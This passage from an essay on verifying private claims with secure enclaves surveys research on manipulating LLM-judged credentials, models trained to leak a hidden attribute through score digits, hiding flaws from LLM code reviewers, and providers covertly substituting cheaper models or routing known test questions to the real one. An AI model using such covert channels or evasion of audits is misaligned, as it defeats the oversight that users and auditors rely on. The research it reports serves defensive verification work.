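Nikon suspended the service, apologized and revoked the certificates it had issued. It told users that the credentials on their existing pictures, including those taken by honest photographers, were no longer valid as proof of provenance. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why this was not enough. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud. The available verification tools also did not check for revoked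 certificates unless the user changed a setting, so the pug image still passed by default and failed only when the check was on. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could and asked the developers of one tool to change the default. The service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

A mediator that accepts signed measurements has to check every time whether they have been revoked. The machine's owner controls the enclave's network and could block that check, so the mediator should reject a record whose status it cannot confirm.

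### A language model as the judge

In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) built a working version of Juels and Koushanfar's protected pipelines, then tested how cheaply a person could mislead it. Juels and Koushanfar are both co-authors of the paper.

The enclave fetches a user's records from approved websites, runs a language model on them with a fixed prompt, and signs the answer as a verifiable credential. In one example, the model processes a person's bank transactions and payroll emails and outputs that the person has had stable employment, citing regular deposits from a single payer over 14 months. A lender sees this conclusion, the prompt, and the names of the sources, but not the transactions or emails.

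Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the sources don't collude with the user, and point out that even then a valid credential doesn't show that the conclusion is true. They worry mainly about a user who shapes the records.

They define this as the source-constrained adversarial example problem. Let *x* be the user's real record, *f* the model, and *T*(*x*) the set of acceptable answers for that record. The user succeeds by producing a changed record *x*′ such that

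- *x*′ is an allowed input, meaning one that the source could really return,
- the cost of getting from *x* to *x*′ is at most a budget ε, and
- *f*(*x*′) is not in *T*(*x*′), so the model judges the changed record wrongly.

A user can add entries to a purchase history by buying things but cannot delete old entries or invent products. Changing the record this way costs the total price of the added purchases. Research on fooling image classifiers usually looks for changes too small for a person to notice. Here the record stays inside the enclave, so nobody would notice even a large change. The user is limited instead by the expense, which is lower for opening a bank account than for buying a house.

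In the last condition, *T* depends only on the record, so it gives the right judgment of the record rather than of the person. If a buyer borrows $800 for a day and the model correctly reports a balance above $1,000, the model has made no error by this definition. A model could be perfectly robust in this sense and still pass on every deception that would fool a careful human reader.

### Buying a better score

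Breckenridge and colleagues tried the attack on a credential for product expertise, which a review site might use to decide whose reviews to trust. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read 20 purchases by a real Amazon customer and rated the customer's familiarity with electronics and technology from 1 to 10. The 20 purchases totaled about $550 on average. The system ignored purchases under $10 so that nobody could pad the history with cheap items.

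A search program chose the extra purchases. It started by filling the budget with the cheapest candidate, then repeatedly picked one of the added items at random and tried others in its place, keeping a swap if it made the correct score less likely. The candidates included cheap electronics, products with dollar amounts in their names, and products with electronics-related words in their names that were not electronics. Breckenridge and colleagues chose them as items likely to confuse the model without changing the right answer. These are the results over 100 samples:

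| What the user could do | Mean deviation from the reference score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 points |
| Add purchases worth up to $20 | 1.24 points |
| Add purchases worth up to $100 | 1.75 points |
| Insert any text | Unlimited, at no cost |

Authentication helps, since a user who could write their own records could move the score as far as they liked for free. But manipulation is still cheap. Spending $20, which buys at most two products with the $10 minimum, nearly tripled the average error. Adding a single product generally worked best. Spending more brought diminishing gains, perhaps because the search was too simple to use the money well. Breckenridge and colleagues call the credential relatively vulnerable to motivated manipulation and regard the figures as a lower bound on what a better attack could do.

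The true danger may be smaller than the table suggests. The search pushed the score away from the reference in either direction, while a real applicant wants it to go up, so the table doesn't show how much anyone could inflate their rating. The model was also small, and a stronger one would probably be harder to confuse. But the danger may also be larger, because the user keeps the products. If they can resell them, or return them while the purchase stays in their history, the attack costs less than the budget.

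### What counted as true

There is no official register of people's expertise in electronics, so Breckenridge and colleagues needed a substitute for the true score. They asked three larger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same question about the same record, and measured error as the distance from the nearest of the three answers. If the answers were 5, 6 and 7, a score of 7 counted as free of error. The three answers typically differed by one or two points, which is about the size of the effect of $100.

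Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that the credential certifies that a small model roughly agrees with some larger ones, and that a reader should treat it like a human expert's opinion. The larger models can also share a mistake. For example, all four models might give a high rating to someone who buys cameras only as presents, and the experiment would record an error of zero.

Another of their tests compared a model's guesses with customers' household income, which the Amazon data recorded in six brackets. The same small model guessed from 50 purchases, with nobody trying to mislead it, and was wrong by 1.63 brackets on average. Shopping is a noisy guide to income, so the result is weak evidence of the model's ability, but it shows how far a sensible reading of an authentic record can be from the truth.

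Ordinary code is better than a language model for simple facts. The best of the small models found the highest price in a list of 50 purchases only 83 percent of the time, while a few lines of code would find it every time. A mediator should use a language model only for questions that code can't answer.

### What the remedies cost

The mediator can ignore recent records, so that a party has to plan its deception before it knows about the deal. But a lender that does this won't notice that an applicant lost their job last month. The mediator can also require that a fact has held for some time, such as a balance staying above $1,000 for 90 days. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, borrowing $800 to meet that requirement costs about $20, compared with about 22 cents to borrow it for a day. Twenty dollars is still cheap if the deal is valuable, and the rule also turns away honest buyers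 who were paid last week.

Requiring records from several sources means a party who wants to mislead has to shape all of them. This works only if the sources are independent, which is easy to misjudge. In the employment example, the bank and the email provider are separate companies, but the deposits and the payroll emails both originate with the employer. A friend with a company could pay the party a false salary, send the emails and take the money back in cash. A tax record would add some assurance, because the friend would have to pay tax on the invented wages or risk being caught by the tax office.

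Breckenridge and colleagues also suggest using several models, since the added purchases would then have to mislead all of them. That takes more computing, and the same products may mislead models with similar training. They also propose having the model explain its score, which would make odd reasoning easier to spot but reveal more of the private record.

An explanation also gives a dishonest verifier somewhere to hide information. Breckenridge and colleagues tested a verifier that trains the model itself and wants to learn a customer's gender. They trained its model to give scores from 0 to 100 that ended in 0 for women and 5 for men, while staying within five points of the original model's score. The verifier identified the gender correctly 55 to 65 percent of the time, slightly better than chance, and 97 to 100 percent of the time when the score could take any value. The researchers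 expect free text to leak far more than a tightly limited score. Parties who want to protect their secrets should therefore prefer a short answer from a model that neither of them trained, even though a bare score is harder to audit.

### Checking a claim against other private data

An enclave can compare a claim with information that the party would never show to the other side. *Glimmers* (Lie and Maniatis, 2017) proposes this for services that learn from their users, such as a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. Each phone calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly one word suggests another, and the service combines the weights from many phones. To protect privacy, the phones disguise their weights with random numbers that cancel out in the total. But a user can then submit a weight of 538 to promote a political slogan without the service seeing it.

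A Glimmer is a small enclave program on the user's device that checks the weights before they are disguised and signs them if they pass. A simple check would reject 538 but accept an invented 0.9. A stricter check would also compare the weights with what the user typed. If a user submits a photograph of a place to a map service, the program could examine the phone's location history, a fingerprint of the camera and other photographs from the same day. To cheat, the user would then have to fabricate a consistent set of evidence instead of one number.

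Lie and Maniatis note that each stricter check makes the program larger and more complex, which makes it harder to confirm that the program keeps secrets. Their paper sets out a design and reports no tests of it. Another weakness, which they mention only in passing, is that the enclave gets this evidence through the device's operating system, which the cheat may control, so the same person could supply both the claim and the evidence for it. The comparison is more useful to a mediator if the second record comes from someone else, such as a delivery company whose receipts should match the seller's claim of a full warehouse.

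Cheating is also easier for someone who knows what the program will check. Lie and Maniatis suggest sending the checking rules to the enclave encrypted, so that the user never sees them, and limiting the enclave's reply to a single bit, so that the hidden rules can't leak much of the user's data. This suits a website trying to detect bots, but not two companies that each want to read the mediator's code before trusting it. They could instead publish the rules, have the seller commit to a full list of its stock, and then let the enclave pick at random which delivery receipts to fetch.

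## Can the mediator test what a party discloses?

If a party discloses a program or an AI model, the mediator can run it inside the enclave to see whether it does what its owner claims. Nobody else has to vouch for it, and the other party needs to learn only the result. The mediator can't directly test claims about physical things this way, such as whether a warehouse is full.

### Selling a working exploit

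An exploit is code or data that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Many companies pay outsiders who find such flaws in their products, so that they can fix the flaws before criminals use them. The sale is risky for whoever goes first. If the finder sends the exploit first, the company can fix the flaw and refuse to pay. If the company pays first, it may receive an exploit that doesn't work.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Sealed-Glass Proofs*, solve this by combining an enclave with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. In outline, a sale works as follows:

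1. The company publishes a test program and locks the payment in the contract. The test program includes the software under attack and a definition of success, such as reading a file that should be off limits.
2. The finder starts the test program in an enclave on their own computer and gives it the exploit.
3. The enclave runs the exploit against the software. If the attack succeeds, the enclave encrypts the exploit so that only the company can read it, and signs a statement that the encrypted file contains a working exploit.
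4. The contract trades the payment for the encrypted file.

The company can't take its money back after seeing the exploit, and the finder can't collect the money without a working exploit. The finder also can't test one exploit and deliver another, because the signature covers the encrypted file.

The enclave in this scheme is like a sealed glass box. Nobody can change the computation, but the owner of the computer may watch all of it. Enclaves have often leaked secrets through side channels, such as the pattern of a program's memory accesses. Such a leak does no harm here because the secret is the exploit, and the finder, who owns the computer, already has it. The scheme therefore needs only integrity from the enclave, meaning that the agreed program runs unaltered and the signature is genuine.

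A transparent enclave still has to keep some things secret. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022), which describes the same kind of enclave, lists the signing key and the random number generator. The key is the weak point today, because a finder with the $1,000 memory-reading device described earlier could steal it from their own server and sign a statement about an exploit that doesn't exist. Moving the test to a neutral data center prevents this, but the exploit is then on someone else's machine, so the enclave has to keep it secret as well.

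The glass box also fails if the company has its own secret, such as an unreleased version of its software, because the finder would see it.

### Selling an invention

A short program can check whether an exploit works, but valuing an invention takes judgment. In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) have the AI agents do this in the enclave sale described at the start. The name combines AI with NDA (non-disclosure agreement).

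For a seller, showing an invention can mean giving it away, a dilemma known as Arrow's disclosure paradox, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. Stephenson and colleagues cite John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. After he showed officials his clock, they kept changing the conditions for the prize, and he waited about forty years and needed a king's help to collect it.

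In their model, an invention is worth ω to the buyer, where ω lies between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely. Only the seller knows it. By developing the invention alone, the seller could earn α₀ω, where α₀ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The seller chooses how much of the value to disclose, ω̂, which can be at most ω. If the buyer then pays a price *P*, the payoffs are:

- seller: *P* + α₀(ω − ω̂)
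- buyer: ω̂ − *P*

Without an enclave, the buyer can take what it has seen and set *P* to zero. The seller expects this, discloses nothing and keeps α₀ω.

With an enclave, the sale has five steps:

1. The seller learns ω.
2. Both parties decide whether to send agents into the enclave. If either refuses, there is no sale.
3. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent as much of the invention as the enclave can safely protect.
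4. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain. The buyer's agent makes an offer within its budget or leaves. The seller's agent checks that the offer matches the split they agreed on, and accepts or leaves.
5. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise it deletes everything.

The agents divide the value by Nash bargaining, a standard rule that maximizes the product of what the two sides gain from a deal. Writing *u*ₛ and *u*ᵦ for the payoffs of the seller and the buyer, the agents maximize

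(*u*ₛ − α₀ω̂) × *u*ᵦ, where *u*ₛ + *u*ᵦ = ω̂

The solution splits the gain equally. The seller receives what it could have earned alone plus half of the rest, so the price is

*P* = θω̂, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2

In the earlier example, a good AI model was worth 100 to the buyer and 60 to the seller. Then α₀ is 0.6 and θ is 0.8, so the price is 80 and each side gains 20.

The main result, Theorem 1, is that there is only one equilibrium if the agents serve their owners perfectly and the enclave is secure enough for an invention of this value. In that equilibrium, the seller discloses everything (ω̂ = ω) and the buyer pays θω. The seller has no reason to disclose less, because that would shrink the amount the agents divide. Both parties do better than they would without the enclave.

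### How much the enclave can protect

"Secure enough" means that nobody could profit by breaking in. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among enclaves at several companies. In their example there are five, and any three could combine their shares to recover the invention, but two would learn nothing. If three collude to steal an invention worth ω, each gains ω/3 if they get away with it and loses *C* if someone catches them. With a probability *p* of being caught, they have no reason to try as long as

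(1 − *p*) × ω/3 ≤ *pC*

Stephenson and colleagues put *p* at only 4.4 percent, but they estimate *C* at $7.5 billion, assuming a company caught stealing would lose its whole enclave business. An invention worth up to about $1 billion would then be safe. They call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result is very sensitive to them. If a company would lose only a tenth of that business, the limit falls to about $100 million. The calculation also covers only theft by the companies that run the enclaves, not theft by a buyer who forges an attestation to get the seller to send the invention to a fake enclave.

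A seller whose invention is worth more than the limit can still gain by disclosing part of it. Partial disclosure makes sense for a collection of trade secrets but not for a program that runs only when it is complete.

### What if the agents make mistakes?

Stephenson and colleagues add a random error, equally likely to be negative or positive, to the price that the buyer's agent offers. When the error is negative, the offer falls short of θω and the seller's agent refuses it, so half the deals fail. When it is positive, the buyer overpays but stays within its budget, which they set at θ, the right price for the most valuable invention possible.

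With the budget cap and θ at 0.6, the buyer profits on average as long as the largest possible error is below 0.6, compared with 0.4 without the cap. The cap helps less when the seller has a good alternative to selling. At θ = 0.8, as in the sale of the good AI model, the same formulas put the limit at about 0.22 with the cap and 0.20 without it.

For very large errors, up to twice θ in either direction, the buyer's expected payoff works out to

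(6 − 11θ)/24

This is positive only if θ is below 6/11, or about 0.545. Since θ is (1 + α₀)/2, the seller's own use of the invention would have to be worth less than a tenth of its value to the buyer. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the scheme tolerates surprisingly poor agents, but for errors this large, this is true only when the seller would gain very little from the invention without a deal.

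### The assumption behind the theorem

The seller in this model can understate the invention's value but never overstate it. Stephenson and colleagues justify this in a footnote by saying that a player "logically cannot reveal more information value than it possesses". In another footnote, they say that the agents must be able to assess the invention accurately enough. They therefore assume that every disclosure is hard evidence, in the sense used earlier, that the invention is worth at least what the seller says.

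The theorem fails without that assumption. If the buyer's agent had to take the seller's word for ω, every seller would claim a value of 1 and ask for θ, while the average invention is worth only 0.5. At θ = 0.8, the buyer would lose 0.3 per deal on average, so it would not participate.

In the earlier sale of an AI model of unknown quality, the test raises the average gain from 15 to the full 25. The enclave's secrecy makes it safe for the seller to show the model, but the last 10 comes entirely from the buyer's agent's ability to tell a good model from a poor one.

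The assumption is more reasonable for some goods than for others. An agent can run a new compression algorithm on a thousand files and measure how much smaller they get. It can read the formula of a new drug, but the drug's value depends on how patients respond, which the agent cannot observe from inside the enclave. The seller could supply trial records, but may have shaped them or picked the favorable ones.

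The agent's mistakes may also not be random. If an agent always overvalues inventions by the same amount, the buyer can tell it to offer less, as Stephenson and colleagues point out. But the seller chooses what the agent reads. A seller with a worthless invention can write a description designed to impress a language model, and has the most to gain from doing so. The budget still limits what the buyer can lose on one deal, but a buyer who lowers it to guard against such descriptions will miss the best inventions, whose sellers won't accept so little.

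*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes the enclave as a way for a buyer to promise to forget. In one of its examples, an American agent in Moscow wants to sell the KGB a list of American spies. The KGB won't buy the list unchecked, and won't pay once it has read the names. The agent could safely show the list if the KGB could reliably forget it unless it paid. But forgetting doesn't verify the names. To do that, the KGB would have to compare them with files it already has, so its own secrets would have to go into the enclave too, and a glass box would not be enough.

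### Agents that hold back

A test also requires the seller's agent to hand over the invention, which it may refuse to do if it doubts the enclave. In the NDAI model, an agent that disclosed only half the value of the good AI model would receive 40, and the seller would keep a remainder worth 30 to it. The total of 70 is less than the 80 from full disclosure, and the buyer's gain falls from 20 to 10. The loss could be greater in practice because half an AI model cannot be tested.

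The models in Bottazzi and Park's experiment, which covered ten inventions and 2,000 runs, differed widely in ways the averages reported earlier don't show. When a successful attestation followed the bare claim of being in an enclave, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its disclosure from 0.57 to 0.16 and GPT-4o lowered its by 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed little in every case, reaching only 0.25 after a successful attestation. A failed attestation lowered disclosure in all ten models, by 40 to 99 percent.

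Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models reliably recognize danger but not safety. They may be reading too much into the scores, because they treat low disclosure as a sign of doubt about the enclave, and a model may hold back in its first answer simply because negotiators usually do. They acknowledge that the link between disclosure and awareness may be more complicated. But their results are consistent with an earlier trial using the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances. They expected language models to form more alliances when talks were private and the program deleted any that produced no pact. Instead, the models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances.

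A company can avoid much of this problem if the ordinary software that verifies the attestation also loads the invention directly into the test program. The agent would still bargain over the price, but its doubts could no longer prevent the test.

### Testing a private AI model with private questions

When the object is an AI model, the buyer or an outside auditor often wants to test it with questions that the developer has never seen, because a developer who knew the questions could train the model on them. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model's parameters, which anyone could copy. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to keep both secret. (An earlier passage mentioned a different work with almost the same name, about scanning source code.) Their procedure has three steps:

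1. **Prepare.** If the model is too large for the enclave, an enclave makes a smaller version by storing the parameters less precisely. It publishes an attestation that links the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
2. **Audit.** The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted questions and scoring code. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox, which stops it from interfering with anything else, and releases a single overall result. It signs that result together with the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the attestation goes into a public log.
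3. **Use.** When a customer wants to use the model, an enclave loads it only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the customer's question, the model and the audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The enclaves could not use a graphics processor and had limited memory, so they compressed the parameters from 16 bits to 4. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared the results with three setups that had no enclave, two of which appear here:

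| | Enclave, compressed model | Same number of ordinary processor cores, compressed model | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave made little difference to accuracy. With 500 questions, chance alone can easily produce a gap of one or two percentage points. The gap with the graphics processor was larger, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute it mainly to the compression and to a shorter limit on the model's input.

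The cost is a bigger problem. Schnabl and colleagues say their audits cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics processor, but this figure is for ordinary cores without an enclave. By the prices in their table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much. It is also more than 100 times slower, so a test that generates a million tokens would take about six days.

Most of this overhead comes from the old hardware. Schnabl and colleagues expect it to fall to about five times on graphics processors that support enclaves, and newer work suggests it can be much lower. Trask and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single processor of this kind, an Nvidia H100, for which they cite an overhead of less than 5 percent. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. They have yet to try many graphics processors working together, which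 the largest models need.

A private model usually comes with private software to run it, and the auditor needs to know that this software won't send the questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the developer hide parts of the code as long as those parts call only functions on an approved list. These functions are basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data over a network. A program checks the hidden code against the list, so the auditor doesn't have to read it. This didn't work fully for Gemini, because Google's software relied on its own private functions.

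The buyer of an AI model could use the same arrangement. The buyer would put secret test questions into the enclave, the seller would put in the model, and the mediator would set the price from the model's score, using a schedule the two parties had agreed on beforehand. The seller could no longer lie about the score, but a model can do well on a test and still not meet the buyer's needs.

### Reviewing code that stays private

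Some claims about software are hard to test by running it. Breckenridge and colleagues give the example of Bob, who runs an online payment service and says that it deletes customers' card numbers after each payment. A customer could use the service a thousand times and never learn whether a copy remains. The answer is in the source code, which Bob wants to keep private.

Their system for turning private records into credentials can handle this case too. Bob gives his code to an enclave in which a language model reviews it. The enclave then issues a credential of the form

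(*audit*, H(*code*), *attestation*)

where *audit* is the model's finding and H(*code*) is a hash of what it read. Bob publishes this once. His service also runs in an enclave, and whenever a customer connects, the service's own attestation reports the hash of the code it is running. The customer accepts the finding only if the two hashes match. If Bob changes his code, the hash changes too, and he needs a new review.

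This goes further than what companies offer now. Breckenridge and colleagues cite as an example Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices on attested servers. Apple publishes only part of the security-critical source code, so users have to trust the company's own checks of the rest.

As a demonstration, Breckenridge and colleagues had the system review a small web server. The model found a password-like key written into the code and a flaw that would let an attacker send commands to the database. Both are common mistakes that many simpler tools also catch, and a test on one toy program doesn't show how often the model would miss a subtle flaw in a large one.

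It shows even less about what would happen if Bob wanted the model to miss something. He wrote the code, so he could hide a flaw where language models tend not to look, or add comments that explain it away. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks could hide flaws or leak details of the code, and leave them for later work. Misleading the model in their experiment with purchase histories at least cost money, but Bob can change any line of his code for free.

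### Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

A party can also prove something about a secret object without special hardware, with a zero-knowledge proof. *Confidential Computing Proofs* (Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods. In its example, Alice wants to rent Bob's sailboat. Bob requires a renter who is at least 30, has a sailing license, can pay, and has insurance or enough money to do without it. Alice meets the conditions but doesn't want to show him her documents.

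With an enclave, Alice starts a program that contains Bob's conditions and gives it her documents. If they meet the conditions, the program gets an attestation from the chip, and Alice sends the attestation to Bob. He checks that it comes from a genuine chip, that the program correctly expresses his conditions, and that the program was checking this rental. The attestation reveals nothing else about her documents, because the chip measured the program before she supplied them.

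A zero-knowledge proof could replace the attestation and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. The two methods differ mainly in these respects:

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing to produce the proof | Under 10% | Several orders of magnitude |
| Programs it can handle | Most existing software | Programs that someone has turned into equations |
| Private inputs | Can come from several parties | One party must hold them all |
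| Main thing to trust | The chip and whoever has access to it | The mathematics and the software that applies it |

The first two rows matter most for large objects. Checking a website's chain of certificates, a routine task, took 3 million equations in one system, and Russinovich and colleagues estimate that proving it would take one to two minutes with newer methods. Running a large AI model takes far more computation. There is little difference for the person checking the result, because both kinds of proof take a fraction of a second to verify.

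The third row rules out an ordinary zero-knowledge proof for the audits described above. To prove how its model scored on the auditor's questions, the developer would need the questions. An enclave can take the model from the developer and the questions from the auditor, and reveal neither.

Stephenson and colleagues add that even if zero-knowledge proofs were effortless to produce, a buyer might not know which properties to ask about. A buyer who wants a forklift might ask for proof that a secret object can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline. The proof is valid and the buyer pays, but the object is an elephant that needs 40 gallons of water a day, which the buyer didn't think to ask about. An agent in an enclave can inspect the object before deciding what to ask.

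They also note that a proof can reveal too much, since just learning that something is possible may help a rival. During the Second World War, for example, news that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have told other countries which approach to pursue. An enclave avoids this only if a failed negotiation reveals nothing about the test results.

Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust than enclaves. If the proof system is sound, a party can't prove a false statement even if it owns the computer and attaches equipment to the memory. Trusting an enclave's result means trusting the chip's design, manufacture and physical security. Russinovich and colleagues note that an undetected hardware error, caused by overheating or a cosmic ray, could lead an enclave to sign a false result, whereas a zero-knowledge proof damaged this way would fail verification. Most of them work at Microsoft,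 which sells enclave computing, but they describe these weaknesses openly. They wrote before the cheap attacks on Intel's signing keys, which make the difference in trust larger than it looked in 2024.

Both methods work only if someone has written the right test. If Bob's program doesn't check that the license is in Alice's name, she can pass with a friend's license under either method, and Bob will never see the document that would have revealed the mistake. Both also need the licensing office's signature to rule out a license that Alice typed herself.

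The parties can sometimes use zero-knowledge proofs for some claims and enclaves for others. A zero-knowledge proof may be worthwhile for a claim simple enough to express in a few equations, such as a balance above $1,000 in a signed bank statement, particularly if the person making the claim also owns the computer. A test of a large model on someone else's secret questions needs an enclave, preferably one in a data center that neither side controls.

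## Does a passed test describe what the other party will get?

Suppose the seller's AI model answers 90 percent of the buyer's secret questions correctly inside the enclave. The buyer may still be disappointed, because the seller could deliver a different model or the questions could miss something the buyer needs. The score could also come from practice or luck, or the model could behave differently after the test.

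### Delivering the tested copy

An enclave can rule out a switch after the test by handing over the copy it tested, as in the exploit sale described earlier. This doesn't work if the seller keeps a model and sells access to it. The test result then has to be tied to the model in use, usually with a hash, as in the audit procedure of Schnabl and colleagues.

A hash of the wrong thing leaves room for a switch. A reviewer reads a program's source code, but the computer runs a compiled version with a different hash. *Attestable Audit* links the two with a pair of certificates, each signed by an enclave:

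- build certificate: (H(*source*), H(*settings*), H(*program*))
- audit certificate: (H(*source*), H(*settings*), *findings*)

The customer checks that the first two entries agree and that H(*program*) matches the attestation of the running service.

A provider can also change an AI model's behavior without changing its parameters, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave addresses this by signing each answer together with the system prompt and the hashes of the model and the private inputs.

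With bindings like these, the enclave ensures that the delivered model is the one that was tested, as long as nobody has forged the attestations. It also adds little overhead. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 8 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100 processor with and without enclave protection. With 64 requests at once, the model produced text about 3 percent more slowly in the enclave, and users waited 16 percent longer for the first word. The bigger obstacle is that providers have to agree to use enclaves, run software that outsiders can inspect, and give customers a way to check the model's hash.

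### Spotting a substitute from its answers

Without attestation, a customer of an AI service sees only text, and the provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 academic papers and tested three popular ones closely. Eleven of the 24 models they offered failed a check that compares a model's answers with the known response patterns of other models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. The researchers caution that the check can support a suspicion of substitution but can't prove it, and the results may not apply to the other 14 services.

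A provider that cheats carefully is harder to catch. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of a version with compressed parameters, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of the two sets of answers worked for some large models, but it failed when the provider used the compressed version for only a fifth of the requests. Standard test questions are even weaker evidence, because a provider can recognize them and send only those to the real model.

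*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, does better on partial substitution. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model, and uses it to measure how surprising each returned answer is. Write *s*ₜ for the surprise of the answer's *t*-th token (a word or part of one), *h*ₜ for the surprise the model would expect at that point, and *v*ₜ for its variance. The answer's score is

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *h*ₜ) / √(Σ*v*ₜ)

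If the claimed model wrote the answer, *z* should rarely exceed 3. But honest providers use different settings, which can make all their answers slightly more or less surprising. The auditor therefore first adjusts the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, until the batch's scores center on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

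TokenRhythm tested the method on real answers, mixed to imitate a provider that sends 10 percent of its requests to a substitute. These are the results for 200 ordinary requests to a service that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B:

| Substitute | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 69% |
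| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% |

The false-alarm rate stayed below 7 percent on all 26 honest services tested, and an audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. But the last row shows that a provider could substitute the previous release of the same model without being detected.

Needing a copy of the claimed model is a serious limitation when that model is secret. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, points out that the customer of a closed model can only compare the service with its own past answers. This comparison may reveal a change, but it can't show that the service was using the right model at the start. A mediator could help by keeping the tested copy in its enclave and using it to score the service's later answers, without showing the copy to the buyer.

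A provider can also commit to a particular model without an enclave. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and returns a cryptographic commitment to some of the model's internal numbers with every answer. It then has to prove that randomly chosen answers came from the committed model. Checking only a sample reduces the computation needed. A zero-knowledge proof for a single answer can take up to 15 minutes with a 13-billion-parameter model, according to *From Models to Services*.

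### A genuine warhead to compare with

Physical objects have no hash. Arms control experts have worked for decades on how to show that an object is a real nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Past treaties between the United States and Russia mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. A future treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would need a way to verify them, because otherwise a country could hand over fakes and keep the real ones.

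One method compares each object with a reference warhead. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a device that does this without recording what either object looks like. It sends neutrons through the object into detectors in which they leave bubbles. Suppose a detector would collect *N* bubbles with nothing in the way and *r* with the reference in the way. Before the inspection, the owner secretly loads the detector with *N* − *r* bubbles. An inspected object then adds *x* more, for a total of

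(*N* − *r*) + *x*

If the object matches the reference, *x* equals *r* apart from random noise, and every detector shows *N*. The inspector would have seen the same number with no object there, and so learns nothing about the design.

The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly decides which loaded detectors go with which object, including the reference. Suppose there are nine fakes and one real reference, and the owner loads nine sets of detectors to match the fakes and one to match the reference. Every set is then paired with an object it matches only one time in ten. If the device misses a mismatch one time in ten, the cheating goes undetected with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating the test lowers this probability.

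Philippe and colleagues tried the device on hidden arrangements of steel and aluminum cubes. It clearly detected three of four altered arrangements. The fourth, in which an aluminum cube replaced a steel one, gave a weaker signal that would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time.

The device only shows that the objects match the reference. If the reference is a fake, the owner can present ten identical fakes and pass every time. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, call the authenticity of the reference the method's "most fundamental challenge".

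The owner's interests can solve this problem where physics doesn't. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) suggests that inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a warhead at random from a missile that is ready for use. The warhead is very likely to be real, because a country that put fakes on its missiles would have no deterrent. Both sides then guard it until the comparison. The inspectors can also take warheads from several missiles and compare them with each other.

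A buyer of an AI model could borrow this idea by having the enclave test the model that the seller's paying customers are using, at a time the buyer chooses without warning, rather than a copy the seller prepared for the sale. The seller would lose business if it gave those customers a worse model, and it would have to give all of them any better model it wanted tested.

Warhead inspectors also distrust the measuring equipment, much as the parties to a deal may distrust an enclave's chip. Modern chips have too many tiny parts for anyone to rule out a hidden function. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues therefore built a neutron counter from about 500 simple electrical parts, large enough to X-ray or take apart (*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, 2026). But it can do only one narrow job, and nobody could run an AI model on such a device.

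For physical goods, an enclave does little to ensure that the delivered object matches the tested one. It can compare two sets of measurements in secret, but somebody has to guard the object from the test until delivery.

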